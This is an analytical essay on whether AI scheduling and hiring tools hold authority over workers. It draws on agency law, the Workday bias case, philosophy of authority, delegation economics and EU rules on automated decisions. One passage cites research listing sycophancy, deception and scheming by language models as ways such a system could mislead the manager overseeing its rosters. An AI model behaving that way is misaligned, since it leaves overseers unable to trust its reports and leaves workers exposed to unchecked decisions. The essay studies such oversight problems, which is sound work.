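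Mobley's case therefore supports the claim that no authority passes to software, but it casts doubt on the assumption that the employer is the only party acting through it. Lin asked Workday's lawyers to suppose that a vendor knowingly supplied a tool that screened out everyone who had attended a historically Black college, and that the employers using it did not know. The lawyers accepted that an employer would be liable for intentional discrimination only if it knew. Lin observed that if the vendor were not liable as an agent, it appeared that nobody would be. An employer could similarly escape responsibility for a roster by blaming the vendor's software, while the vendor replied that the employer had made the decision.

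Which vendors count as agents depends on what their software does. Lin contrasted tools that apply an employer's criteria "in a rote way" with tools that take part in the decision by recommending some candidates and rejecting others. As the law firm Seyfarth notes, she accepted that spreadsheets and email systems are not agents, because nobody has delegated responsibility to them. The optimiser at Suita seems closer to a spreadsheet, because it applies weights that its developers settled with the operational staff. A vendor whose language-model agent decides what "be fair about weekends" means seems closer to Workday. Mobley's claim concerns hiring, so applying this reasoning to rosters is conjecture, although setting hours is as traditional an employer function as choosing staff.

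Control is difficult to establish under this theory, since employers generally cannot inspect how a vendor's model ranks people. Chang answers that agency requires only a right of control, which a principal keeps even if it rarely uses it. An employer can cancel the contract, disable or reconfigure a feature, audit the results and overrule individual decisions. Chang would also treat a recommendation that recruiters almost never reject as if it were the decision. But if an employer downloads a published model and runs it itself, Chang finds no agency relationship with the publisher, because the employer has delegated nothing to it. A warehouse that built its scheduler this way would have no vendor as an intermediary between it and its workers.

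Workday's defence is a version of the instrument view. Its spokesperson told ITPro, in *‘The claims in the suit are false’*, that its customers "maintain full control of their hiring process". Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) quotes a brief in which the company calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge".

No court has yet decided whether that is true. In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed applicants with age claims to join the case as a group, and more than 15,000 did. In June 2026 she refused to dismiss most of the plaintiffs' newer claims, according to CNA's *Workday must face California lawsuit over AI bias in job screening tools*. The plaintiffs then asked her to certify classes that could include millions of people. Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026) reports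 that Workday opposed certification on 10 November 2026 and asked her to dissolve the existing group. Workday argues that each customer configures the software differently and that employers make their own decisions. Lin plans to hear the class question in March 2027 and has not ruled on whether to dissolve the age group.

### How much of agency law to borrow

Even if an AI system is not legally an agent, agency law may still be a useful guide to handling it. Legal scholars disagree about how far to take the comparison. Kolt takes it far, combining agency law with the economics of principal-agent problems, which studies the costs that arise when an agent's behaviour diverges from the principal's goals. He imagines a user who tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail platform within a few months. This instruction leaves open whether the agent may use any platform and any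 method, when it must report back, and whether it may pass work on to other agents.

A human warehouse scheduler whose boss tells her to cut overtime will normally understand that she shouldn't do it by overworking the same six people, and under agency law she should read her instructions in light of what her principal would reasonably want. If an AI system does the scheduling, the firm has to make sure that it stays within the same unstated limit. Kolt doubts that the usual remedies for bad agents will be enough, because incentives, monitoring and enforcement may work poorly on systems that make uninterpretable decisions at great speed.

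Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, argue that because AI agents are "fundamentally software", agency law should serve as a list of harms to avoid and computer science should supply the ways to avoid them. An application programming interface (API), for example, limits the requests one program can make of another. If the payroll server accepts no commands from the scheduler, the scheduler cannot cut anyone's wages, whereas agency law would only let the worker challenge the cut afterwards. They would also borrow duties of loyalty and rules about conflicts of interest from the law, because computer science's theory of agents lacks them, and add them to the training that aligns a model with human values. They warn that describing software as a representative of humans helps those who want to claim that it is conscious or generally intelligent.

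The API does not help a worker who is assigned three Saturdays in a row. The firm permits the scheduler to assign shifts, and that permission covers bad assignments as well as good ones.

Cheong and co-authors reject the analogy most firmly. A human agent normally serves one principal at a time, but an AI agent is steered by several parties: those who train the model, those who host it, those who build a product around it, and the user. Their rules can conflict, so the system can't give any of them undivided loyalty. It can't be a subagent either, because the law expects a subagent to be personally liable to the principal and to put the principal's interests above those of the agent who appointed it. Cheong and co-authors give the example of LitAI, an imaginary literary agency that uses AI to pitch new authors' books to publishers. The author's agent is the company, which must take full responsibility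 for what its AI does. In their view, the legal agent is the party that deploys the system, and this would remain so even if the law made AI systems persons.

This strengthens the case that the system has no authority of its own, but it also makes the system harder to describe as an "instrument". One person directs a hammer, whereas several parties can shape what the warehouse's model does. Its training might stop it from giving anyone a sixth night shift in a row, while a vendor's hidden instructions make it prefer cheap swaps. If the firm knows about neither, calling the roster the firm's own act identifies who should answer for it but poorly describes how it was produced.

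Critics also question the Restatement's comment, which infers that programs cannot be agents from the fact that they are not persons. Chopra and White's example of Roman slaves casts doubt on that inference. The comment is persuasive guidance from a private body, so courts may decline to follow it, and the words "at present" suggest that the drafters expected to revisit it. The drafters of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act were more explicit in 1999, when they foresaw programs that might act autonomously as well as automatically and said that courts could then interpret "electronic agent" to recognise the new abilities. Still, courts could adopt Chopra and White's proposal without giving the system any standing to command the worker.

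### Who can give an order

Legal incapacity may be only a convention that legislators could change, but several philosophical arguments point to obstacles that are harder to remove. One draws on Raz, whose conditions for legitimate authority seemed easy for machines to meet. In *Authority, Law, and Morality* (1985), he argued that a directive can bind people only if it is, or is at least presented as, someone's view of how they ought to behave. The lowest total of penalty points is not such a view. If the Suita roster expresses one, it is the view of the people who decided that uneven Saturdays should carry a weight of 120,000.

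A language-model agent is a harder case because it might write to the worker, "I've put you on Saturday because Tom's forklift licence has expired," and so present its output as a judgement about what she should do. That may be enough to meet Raz's condition as he words it. The instrument theorist can answer that the firm is presenting the view in words its software composed, just as a company can send a form letter containing "we regret" without anyone there regretting anything.

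Stephen Darwall's objection concerns the relation between whoever gives an order and whoever receives it. In *The Second-Person Standpoint* (2006), he argued that to make a demand of someone is to claim the standing to hold them to account for meeting it. When a sergeant orders a platoon to fall in, the soldiers' reason to do so comes from her authority to demand it and their responsibility to comply. In Darwall's view, anyone who makes such a demand also presupposes that both parties can recognise this kind of standing and hold themselves to it.

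He later turned this argument against Raz. Even if a person does better by following another's directives, the other may have no right to complain when she ignores them. Suppose an app tells a worker when to go to bed, and she sleeps best when she follows it. If she stays up late, she is being foolish, but she has not wronged the app. If she skips her Saturday shift, she may wrong the firm and the five colleagues who have to cover for her, but it is hard to see how she wrongs the AI scheduler.

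Robert Adams reached a related conclusion in *Finite and Infinite Goods* (1999), where he held that to have an obligation is to be required to do something by another person or group, and that the value of the relationship helps give the requirement its force. He thought that even a divine command needs a sign that God intentionally causes and means as a command. On this view, the warehouse roster can be a sign by which the firm commands, even if the software intends nothing, because the firm intends its staff to follow whatever roster appears on the app.

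Defenders of the system's authority will point out that a firm isn't a human being either. It resents a missed shift only in the sense that some of its people do, yet most of us accept that workers owe it duties. But a company can make and keep promises, it owns property from which it can pay compensation, and its officers can explain and apologise on its behalf. Present AI systems lack most of these features. Legislators could give a system assets and require it to be insured, which would provide compensation, but this wouldn't create anyone who could recognise having treated the worker badly. How much this matters depends on whether accountability is mainly about getting a remedy or also about facing someone who can accept blame.

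The defender suggested earlier that the system could give the order while the firm answers for it. Darwall's account makes this division difficult, because the standing to demand something includes the standing to hold people to it. A firm may pay for its supervisor's mistakes, but the worker can still blame the supervisor. When an order comes through the scheduler, the worker has to say to the firm everything she could say to whoever gave the order, so it would be simpler to conclude that the firm gave it.

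Seth Lazar's doubts are more about justification. *Automatic Authorities* describes automated systems that somebody uses to exercise power over others by determining what they may know, what they may have and what their options are. He argues that good results do not justify such power unless the right party exercises it and follows a proper procedure. Even a perfectly fair allocation of Saturday shifts would therefore have to meet both conditions. In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2024), he adds that reasonably competent members of a community must be able to tell whether those in power have proper authority and use it legitimately. The powerful must therefore be able to explain their decisions, including the computational tools behind them.

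An opaque scheduler is unlikely to pass this test, so there is reason to doubt that its authority could be justified. But Lazar puts the duty of explanation on the people who hold power, so calling the system an instrument doesn't excuse a firm that can't explain how it works. He is mainly concerned with political communities. His argument is probably weaker for a workplace that people can leave, though the difference may be small for workers with few other job options.

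### The start button

When a manager asks a colleague to take over the roster, the colleague can refuse or ask for another week. If she accepts, she takes on an obligation, and the manager can blame her if no roster appears. Someone who starts a dishwasher does not make it responsible for the plates, and must still wash them if they come out dirty. Instrument theorists say that a firm that starts a scheduler is in the same position, because it has acted alone, using a machine, and nobody has accepted any of its responsibility.

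This argument counts heavily against definitions such as the one Tomašev and colleagues give, in which delegation transfers responsibility and accountability along with the task. It also explains why handing work to software differs from handing it to a deputy. Managers usually remain responsible for what their deputies do, but the deputy becomes responsible too, whereas starting a program makes no one else responsible.

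It is less clear that the argument also rules out a transfer of power. In many legal systems, a person can sign a power of attorney before the attorney has agreed to do anything. The document gives the attorney power to act, and most of her duties begin only if she uses it. One party can therefore confer a power alone, even though transferring an obligation requires two. Similarly, a firm that connects a scheduler to its staff app might give the scheduler effective control over who works on Saturday while keeping all the responsibility.

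### Choices that nobody foresaw

Unlike someone starting a dishwasher, a manager who tells a language-model agent to be fair about weekends may not know even roughly what it will do. The agent might interpret fairness as an equal number of Saturdays over the year, and assign one worker three in a row in October because she had most of the spring off. Nobody at the firm chose or predicted this. The Restatement's comment deals with unanticipated malfunctions, but here the system has arguably done what the manager asked.

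Courts have found it easier to attribute a program's actions to the people behind it when the program follows fixed rules. In *Quoine v. B2C2*, a Singapore case, a fault at a cryptocurrency exchange led automated programs to trade at about 250 times the market rate. The validity of the trades depended partly on whether one side had known that the other was making a mistake. Because a program has no knowledge, the judges asked what the programmer had known and intended when he wrote the code. The trial judge, ruling in 2019, relied on the programs being deterministic and left more independent systems for later cases. No programmer's state of mind could settle why the agent that was told to be fair gave the worker a third Saturday.

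The instrument theorist can reasonably reply that unforeseen choices are common among things that nobody regards as legal agents. The owner of a guard dog can be liable for a bite that she neither ordered nor expected. Similarly, *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) proposes that the law hold the people and companies that use AI to objective standards of conduct, since the programs have no intentions to examine. If an employer filled a Saturday night shift by drawing names from a hat, it would not know in advance whose name would come out, but it would still be the employer that required that person to work.

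An order can therefore be the employer's own even if the employer did not foresee it. But the agent in the example, unlike a draw from a hat, compared one worker's spring with another's and chose one meaning of fairness when others were available. A worker who objects to her third Saturday may want to dispute that comparison. Her manager can truthfully tell her that the firm assigned the shift, but may be unable to name anyone at the firm who made the comparison.

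## The case that an AI system has discretion but no authority

On an intermediate view, the system compared the rosters and chose one of several acceptable ones, and nobody at the firm made that choice. But the worker still owes compliance only to the firm. Such a system is a non-authoritative delegate, which means it has discretion but no authority.

People can also have discretion without authority. A director's secretary may decide who sees the director at three o'clock and who waits until Thursday. The three o'clock visitor comes because the director is expecting her, and if she doesn't turn up, she lets the director down. The secretary's choice still matters a good deal to whoever has to wait.

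*Managing at the Jagged AI Frontier* (Holmström, 2026) proposes that firms write a "delegation contract" for each workflow in which an AI system acts, an internal record of what the system may do, what evidence it needs, when it must stop and how the firm can withdraw its permission. Holmström calls what the contract grants machine authority, but he means a permission to act, or discretion within a mandate.

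The economics of delegation gives a firm reasons to keep the right to decide, even when it lets a system make many decisions.

### How much room to give a delegate

*On The Theory of Delegation* is about the standard version of the delegation problem, which the economist Bengt Holmström introduced in 1977. A principal needs a number, and the right number depends on something that only the delegate knows. The delegate's preferred number differs from the principal's by a fixed amount, called its bias. The principal cannot pay the delegate for choosing well and can only decide which numbers to permit. That restriction makes the model a better fit for software than theories of incentive pay.

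Suppose the decision is how many extra people to call in on Saturday night. Let 0 stand for nobody and 1 for ten people, with every level of need in between equally likely. The system has an accurate forecast and the manager has none. But the system's objective penalises late lorries more heavily than the firm would, so the number it chooses is always too high by b. The firm's loss is the square of the gap between the number called in and the number needed, so an error of four people is four times as bad as an error of two.

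If the firm delegates nothing, it does best to call in five people every week. Its expected loss is the average squared distance from the middle of the range, which is 1/12, or about 0.083. If the system chooses freely, it overshoots by b every time and the loss is b². When b is 0.2, or two people, the loss is 0.040, so the firm does better with a biased delegate that knows the need than with a manager who has to guess.

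The firm can improve on both by forbidding the system to call in more than 1 − b, which here means eight people. While the need is below 1 − 2b, or six people, the cap makes no difference and the loss is b² as before. Above that point the system always calls in eight. This is two too many when the firm needs six, exactly right when it needs eight, and two too few when it needs ten, and the average squared error over the whole stretch is b²/3. Weighting each stretch by its length gives an expected loss of

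(1 − 2b)b² + 2b(b²/3) = b² − 4b³/3

for b up to 1/2. When b is 0.2, the loss is 0.029.

The uncapped system is always off by two people, and the capped one is never off by more than that. The cap therefore never makes the error larger, and it usually makes it smaller when the need is high. Eight is also the best cap, because when the system reaches it, the firm can infer that the need is between six and ten, and eight is the middle of that range.

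| Bias (b) | Firm fixes the number | System chooses freely | System chooses up to 1 − b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.083 | 0.010 | 0.009 |
| 0.2 | 0.083 | 0.040 | 0.029 |
| 0.3 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.054 |
| 0.4 | 0.083 | 0.160 | 0.075 |
| 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

Once the bias passes about 0.29, letting the system choose freely is worse than guesswork, but capping its choice is still better than either. At a bias of 0.5, the cap falls to five people and the system calls in five every week, so the firm is in effect choosing the number itself. The firm can therefore benefit from giving even a badly biased system some discretion, but it should give less as the bias grows.

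These results depend partly on the assumptions. *Optimal Delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008) gives conditions under which the best mandate is a single unbroken range, and shows that they hold when the delegate's preferences are close enough to the principal's. *Relational Delegation* (2007), by the same economists, finds that when one principal deals with a series of delegates, a simple threshold is best for small biases under almost any distribution of the unknown quantity. If a system tends to schedule too few people because its objective counts only wages, the firm needs a floor on staffing instead of a cap.

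A firm will rarely know the bias exactly. Suppose it caps the number at eight because it believes the system overshoots by two, when the system actually overshoots by five. Its loss is then about 0.119, less than half the 0.250 it would lose with no cap, but it would have lost even less by calling in five people every week.

### The manager who checks 20 assignments in 400

A cap limits an AI system even when no one is monitoring it. Many firms also rely on a manager who can change what the system proposes. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) explains why this right may give her little control. A principal with formal authority can always reverse her delegate's choice. But if she knows too little to find a better one, she does best to approve whatever the delegate proposes, and the delegate then has real authority.

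In their model, the principal learns enough to choose for herself with probability E, and the delegate does so with probability e. Her own preferred option is worth B to her. The delegate's preferred option is worth αB on average, where α measures how far their aims agree. Before subtracting the cost of finding out, she can expect

EB + (1 − E)eαB.

Suppose the warehouse system makes 400 assignments a week and a manager closely reviews 20 of them, chosen at random, so E is 0.05. The system always has the information it needs, so e is 1, and the manager would agree with 90% of its assignments. On average, she changes two of the 20 she reviews, and 38 others that she would have changed go through unreviewed. She has formal authority over all 400 assignments but real authority over only 20.

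One time in ten, the system fails to do what she would want, but her records show only two overrides in 400 assignments. Anyone reading them might conclude that the system almost never fails.

The manager may have good reasons for not checking more. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a principal checks more carefully when she has more at stake and when the delegate's aims differ more from hers. If a bad assignment costs the firm £30, and one in ten is bad, checking one more assignment saves £3 on average. If the check takes ten minutes and the manager's time costs £24 an hour, the firm spends £4 to save £3. This calculation includes only the firm's losses. A third Saturday night shift may be a serious hardship for a worker, but if it costs the firm nothing, the manager has no financial reason to check for it.

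In the model, a principal who supervises more subordinates finds it harder to monitor each of them, and she is more likely to approve an urgent decision without checking it. She might spend an hour reviewing a fortnightly roster but no time reviewing the choice of a replacement for someone who calls in sick at five on Saturday.

Reversing a decision also gets harder with time. Aghion and Tirole use the term "contingent delegation" for arrangements in which a delegate acts without approval and the principal can intervene later at some loss. She then intervenes only when she expects to lose more by letting the decision stand. Changing Saturday's draft schedule is easy on Monday, but by Friday the person who would have to fill in has probably made plans.

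### Why the firm should keep a right it seldom uses

The system already settles 380 assignments, so the firm might seem to lose little by giving it the right to settle them, with no manager able to interfere. Aghion and Tirole find two main benefits in giving a delegate formal authority. The delegate shows more initiative, working harder to find good options if nobody can discard them. A delegate who values having the final say will also take the job more readily, or for less pay.

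Neither benefit applies to a scheduler, because it runs the same search whether or not a manager can reject the result, and it has no pay to reduce. Delegation does save the manager time, but she can save the same time by not reviewing assignments while keeping the right to review them. The firm would therefore lose control and gain very little.

There may be an exception. Aghion and Tirole suggest that owners sometimes commit themselves to limiting the harm from painful decisions, such as layoffs, by leaving them to managers whose aims lie between the owners' and the staff's. Similarly, a firm could promise that no manager will change the system's rosters, to reassure workers who have watched managers give the good weekends to their friends. Such a promise might be worth having, but it would be the firm's promise, and workers would complain to the firm if a manager broke it.

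This argument is limited by economists' strict definition of formal authority. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a delegate has formal authority only if the principal cannot overrule him. A shift supervisor whom the site manager can overrule also lacks it, yet most people think that staff have a duty to follow her instructions. The economics explains why the firm should keep the right to decide, but it does not distinguish the AI system from the supervisor. To make that distinction, defenders of the intermediate view need Darwall's argument about who can be wronged, which applies to a supervisor but apparently not to a scheduling system.

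### Where the theory assumes a person

Principal-agent theory studies delegates who have interests of their own. A human scheduler has a wage, a career and perhaps a better job to go to, and her employer can influence her through all three. An AI system has none of these, and although the firm can replace it, the prospect of replacement does not improve an optimiser's search.

Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, argue that agents built on large language models do not meet all the theory's criteria, partly because they doubt whether current systems can genuinely consent to act for anyone. Principals usually manage a better-informed delegate by monitoring it and by using rewards or punishments to realign its incentives. Gabison and Xian point out that to realign an AI system's incentives, a principal would have to understand what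 "motivates" it or assume that it responds to incentives as people do.

The source of the bias also differs. A person might call in too many staff because a well-covered shift is easier to run, whereas the system in the example does it because somebody set the penalty for late lorries too high. Economists can still treat this as a principal-agent problem, as Kolt does, but the solution is different. A firm that discovers a steady excess of two people can lower the penalty or subtract two from every number the optimiser returns. Subtracting two might not work with a human scheduler, who could find out and start asking for two more.

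For the same reason, some results from the economics of delegation do not carry over. Ball and Gao (2024) analyse a delegate who must be induced to gather information, and show that leaving a gap in the range of permitted choices can help, because the gap makes staying uninformed less attractive. Gerardi, Maestri and Monzon, in *Delegation with Endogenous States*, study a similar trade-off between leaving a delegate room to adapt and restricting it so that it makes an effort. Forbidding a scheduler to call in four, five or six people would not make it consult a better forecast, and the firm would get worse rosters on the nights when it needed five.

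With language models, however, the divergence may also have causes besides a badly written objective. Gabison and Xian list sycophancy, deception and scheming among the behaviours that can undermine oversight, and any of these could mislead a manager about how the system reached a roster. They also note that rewording a prompt can change a model's behaviour even if the meaning stays the same. In Bengt Holmström's model, the bias is constant. If the bias instead averages two people but varies from week to week with a standard deviation of one, the loss from free choice rises from 0.040 to 0.050, and subtracting two removes only the constant part of the bias.

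The simplest principal-agent models also assume a single principal, whereas an employer and a vendor may both shape a scheduler. Unlike the software, the vendor has revenue, a reputation and other customers, so its self-interest can influence the roster. If the employer pays the vendor a share of whatever it saves on wages, the vendor has a reason to tune the system towards thinner staffing than the employer would choose if it also counted late lorries and resignations. Principal-agent theory describes this relationship between the two companies well, even though it describes the software badly, and the remedy under that theory would be to change the vendor's fee.

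### Labour cost and predictable hours

In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), Bengt Holmström recounted how his work moved from narrow models of performance pay to models in which employees have several tasks and firms direct them by many means besides money. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991) was an important step in that work and helps explain what happens when a firm can measure only part of what it wants.

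One of their examples is a contractor who remodels a home. The owner can measure whether he finishes on time, but not his courtesy or attention to detail. He divides his effort between the unmeasured qualities, t₁, and the measured one, t₂, and his cost depends only on the total, t₁ + t₂. The owner pays him αx + β, where x is the measurement, α is the amount paid per unit of x and β is a fixed sum. Both kinds of effort are valuable to her, but the job is worth nothing if he puts no effort into the unmeasured qualities.

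Under these assumptions, the best value of α is zero. Any positive reward makes an hour spent on speed more profitable to the contractor than an hour spent on care, so he puts all his effort into speed. Holmström and Milgrom assume that people enjoy working up to a point, so with a fixed fee he will still do a moderate amount of work and divide it as the owner asks. The result holds even if he does not mind risk.

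Labour cost appears in the warehouse's accounts every week, but predictable hours, which workers need to arrange childcare or a second job, may not be recorded anywhere. A manager with a bonus for low labour cost has a reason to change shifts whenever it saves money. Holmström and Milgrom's model suggests paying her a flat salary instead.

That remedy is not available for a scheduler. Suppose one roster costs £9,000 and keeps everyone's shifts the same as last month, while another costs £8,990 and changes the shifts of 14 people. If the objective contains only cost, the system selects the second to save £10. A manager on a flat salary probably wouldn't change 14 people's shifts to save that amount. But if the firm removed cost from the system's objective, the system would have no basis for preferring either roster. Kolt quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's warning that if an objective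 omits something people care about, an AI system will often push it to an extreme value.

The firm can start measuring what it left out. If it adds a charge for every changed shift, the stable roster becomes the better option once the charge exceeds about 71p, which is £10 divided by 14. Somebody has to set that charge, and that person decides how much disrupting a worker's week matters. A flat charge also treats all changes as equal, though a worker with a child in nursery may mind one changed Tuesday more than four changed Thursdays.

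The firm can instead restrict the system. Holmström and Milgrom describe how organisations rely heavily on constraints, in place of performance incentives, when performance is hard to assess. A rule against changing any shift at less than 14 days' notice would protect workers without putting a price on their evenings, but it would also block the replacement that everybody wants when a colleague falls ill. Holmström and Milgrom also find that firms should give the easily measured tasks to one jobholder and the rest to another. On that principle, the system could minimise cost within the notice rule, and a person could handle requests for exceptions.

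### Whether the missing authority is more than a label

If nobody looks at 95% of the system's assignments, a critic can reasonably say that the system is "non-authoritative" only on paper. Advocates of bounded delegation also see this danger. Jonny Holmström warns that when firms redesign their work around AI output, everyone assumes that someone else has checked it, and people become less engaged while remaining formally accountable. For Mateescu, delegation is legitimate only if people keep the practical capacities they need to supervise. A manager who has not built a roster for three years, for example, may no longer recognise a bad one.

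The critic can also argue that a manager's unused right to overrule restrains a roster optimiser less than it would restrain a human deputy. Human subordinates avoid proposing what they expect their boss to reject, so her right to overrule can have a large effect even when she does not use it. For this reason, Aghion and Tirole caution against using the number of overrulings as a simple measure of who has real authority. A deputy whom the manager overrules half of one per cent of the time may have learned what she will accept. A roster optimiser does not hold back proposals in this way unless someone builds her objections into its rules.

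Defenders of the intermediate view can't rely on the firm's power to overrule the system, because the firm can overrule a supervisor too. A more useful test is a case where the worker has nobody to ask.

Suppose the system sends a warehouse worker to dock 4, but the lorry there left an hour ago and three colleagues are struggling at dock 2. If the system had authority over her, its assignment would normally replace her own judgement about where to work. On the view that it has discretion but no authority, she owes her work to the firm, and the assignment is good but not conclusive evidence of how the firm wants her to do it. If the firm would obviously rather have her at dock 2, she breaches no duty by going there. If the firm had told its staff to follow the system even when it seems wrong, she would have a duty to stay at dock 4, but she would owe that duty to the firm, not the system.

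The reserved right also gives the worker someone to complain to. The manager may not know that this is her third Saturday in a row. Approval was automatic because the manager lacked such information, so when she tells the manager, the manager's formal authority over that assignment becomes real. This works only if the manager can change the roster before Saturday, has time to do it, and is not penalized for raising the wage bill. Whether managers use such opportunities is an empirical question.

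Random checks are a poor substitute for complaints. If the manager inspects 20 of 400 assignments each week, she has about an 86% chance of missing all three of the worker's Saturdays, and any one of them would look ordinary by itself. Jonny Holmström's delegation contract includes escalation triggers, which are conditions under which the system must stop and refer a case to a person. The warehouse could make a third consecutive Saturday a trigger. If six such cases arise in a typical week, the manager can examine all six and 14 other assignments. She would then decide every case of this kind without doing more work than before.

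Jonny Holmström proposes that firms review a system's permissions after events such as a model update, a new integration or a shift in the pattern of overrides, and that they treat every increase in its autonomy as a new decision to authorise it. Otherwise a changed default could let the system publish rosters that used to wait for approval. The firm also chooses which assignments trigger a review, and it may leave out those that matter most to workers if they cost the firm nothing.

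## The case that some allocation decisions must be made by a person

Some people hold that a person must make certain decisions about workers, whatever authority or discretion an AI system can have. They would not leave this choice to the firm, because a firm that writes its own escalation triggers can set them so that no manager reviews a worker's third Saturday shift in a row. Someone who thinks the warehouse's scheduler can give binding orders could still agree that some decisions require a person, since companies often let supervisors assign shifts but leave dismissals to the personnel department.

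A strict law can require a person to make the allocation decision. A weaker one can require that a person have the power to override the system's decision, or only that a person review it when the worker asks. With review on request, the system's decision takes effect and the worker has to object to it.

### What the worker stands to lose

Campaigners mostly start from the worker's livelihood. When California's legislature passed a bill on automated dismissals in August 2026, Lorena Gonzalez, president of the state's labour federation, called for human oversight of decisions that affect "a worker's paycheck or livelihood", in a statement released by the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney. Estonia's economy minister, Erkki Keldo, made the same point about couriers and taxi drivers in ERR News' *How will the incoming platform work law affect workers' security?*

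High-stakes decisions require care, but not obviously a person. Managers sometimes dismiss people out of dislike or because of gossip. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo, 2025) cites research suggesting that algorithms may improve on biased or inattentive judges in bail decisions. In his 2020 article "A Right to a Human Decision", the legal scholar Aziz Huq examined the arguments for such a right and concluded that a right to a well-calibrated machine decision would serve people better.

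A system that is accurate on average can still miss the fact that matters in a particular case. An analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 947* (2026), describes a company that put AI cameras in its delivery vans. The system marked drivers down when other cars cut them off, and some drivers lost a bonus as a result. A driver could have told a manager about the other car. The argument from livelihood therefore also depends on the claim that a person can consider facts the system has no category for.

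In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson gave a different reason for wanting a person to decide. They argued, with criminal justice in mind, that whoever passes judgment should be someone who could one day be judged too. The argument applies fairly well to dismissals, since a manager can lose her own job, but less well to rosters, since the people who approve Saturday night shifts seldom work them.

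### Someone who can change the decision

A worker who has lost her job usually wants to hear why from someone who can still change the outcome. Lazar places the duty of explanation on the people who hold power. An explanation is of little use to her if the person giving it can only read out the system's output.

A language-model agent could also read her account of a week in hospital, check the dates and restore her shifts. But the reasons it gives may not be the ones that produced the decision. Caputo points out that American agencies must give their true reasons and may not make up plausible ones afterwards. People rationalise too, but an employer or a court can question a manager under threat of sanctions.

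This argument supports a right of appeal more clearly than it supports a rule that a person must decide first. If a worker can get a sensible answer from a person by lunchtime, it hardly matters that software sent her to dock 4 at nine. It matters when the harm comes before the answer. A dismissed driver who normally earns £390 a week loses £780 if the platform takes two weeks to consider his appeal. Back pay may eventually cover that, but his rent is due before then. Similarly, if a system assigns someone a third Saturday shift on Friday evening, the shift will be over before anybody reads the complaint, and payment can't give the weekend back. The case for a person deciding beforehand is therefore strongest where a decision takes effect quickly and is hard to repair, as with most dismissals and a few shift assignments.

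### Limits on delegated public power

Caputo asks how far people should let AI systems make decisions about governing AI, and he looks for guidance in American administrative law. Congress gives power to agencies that know their fields better than it does but may drift from its aims. It must give them an "intelligible principle" to follow, and on questions of major significance it must be extremely explicit about the power it delegates. Agencies must give reasons, consider the whole record of evidence and let affected people comment on proposed rules. Courts can check that an agency did these things even when they cannot tell whether its decision was right.

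Caputo suggests that some matters, such as critical risk thresholds and the military use of autonomous AI, might not be delegable at all, or only with a great deal of human instruction and oversight. He is more open to delegating allocation. He thinks an AI company could reasonably let an AI system decide which of the company's systems to test most heavily for dangerous behaviour, provided the AI system explains its choices and a person signs off on very large shifts in allocation.

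In a warehouse, this approach would let the scheduler fill ordinary shifts but require a manager's signature before it halved anyone's hours. The comparison with Congress is limited, because the constitution assigns Congress the power to make laws for the public, while a warehouse owner directs staff under contracts and can usually delegate that task to anyone she likes. The argument applies most directly to public employers, such as a hospital whose roster also affects how long patients wait. Even there, the intelligible principle may demand very little. The US Supreme Court has upheld a mandate to regulate broadcasting in the "public interest", so an instruction to allocate weekend shifts fairly might well satisfy the requirement.

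The procedural duties transfer more easily to private firms, which can give reasons and hear objections without a constitutional requirement to do so. Caputo presents his comparison as preliminary, and it does not show that dismissal by a private employer is non-delegable. The argument for that has to rest on the worker's interests or on legislation.

### Article 22 and the symbolic reviewer

Since 2018, Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has given people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by legislation, or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view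 and contest the decision.

A dismissal clearly has legal effects. One Saturday night shift probably isn't significant enough, though a run of them might be. Ride-hailing companies can also argue that automatic assignment is necessary to their contracts, since no dispatcher could match thousands of passengers and drivers by hand. The warehouse would find that harder to argue if its managers were still writing the rosters last year.

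Employers could try to get around the word "solely" by having somebody click "approve". The Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered this in three linked judgments of 4 April 2023 on the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. WageIndicator's *April 2023 – Uber / Drivers* reports that in one of these cases, Uber told several drivers it had deactivated their accounts because they had committed fraud. The drivers lost a significant part of their income and went to court for information about the data and reasoning behind the decisions. According to Personnel Today, Uber replied that human teams had reviewed the decisions and that further detail would expose trade secrets.

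The court found that the reviews were not "much more than a purely symbolic act" (quoted in Fountain Court Chambers, 2023) and overturned the lower court on this point. Uber had not spoken to the drivers in person before shutting them out, and had not shown what its reviewers knew or were qualified to judge. The decisions therefore counted as solely automated. The court also rejected the trade-secrets defence (Eurofound, *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights*).

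The drivers won the right to information, including the factors behind each decision and their relative weight. In October 2023 the Amsterdam District Court found that Uber had failed to comply in the case of two drivers, and the penalties came to €584,000, as their union, ADCU, reported in *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties*.

The judgments also gave drivers a right to an explanation of the systems that matched them with passengers, according to IViR's *Platform worker rights after the Amsterdam Court's Uber & Ola rulings*. Under the GDPR, the duty to explain an automated system's logic applies mainly to decisions that Article 22 covers, so the court was in effect treating ride allocation as something that can significantly affect a driver.

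Later in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on the score. By that reasoning, a roster may still fall under Article 22 even if a manager signs it, if she nearly always accepts the scheduling system's output. The court also read the article as a prohibition, so it applies even if nobody invokes it.

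### Decisions that a human being must take

The European Union's Platform Work Directive (*Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2024) sets stricter rules for platforms such as Uber and Deliveroo, which organise paid work through an app or website. It applies whether the workers are employees or self-employed, but it probably wouldn't cover the warehouse.

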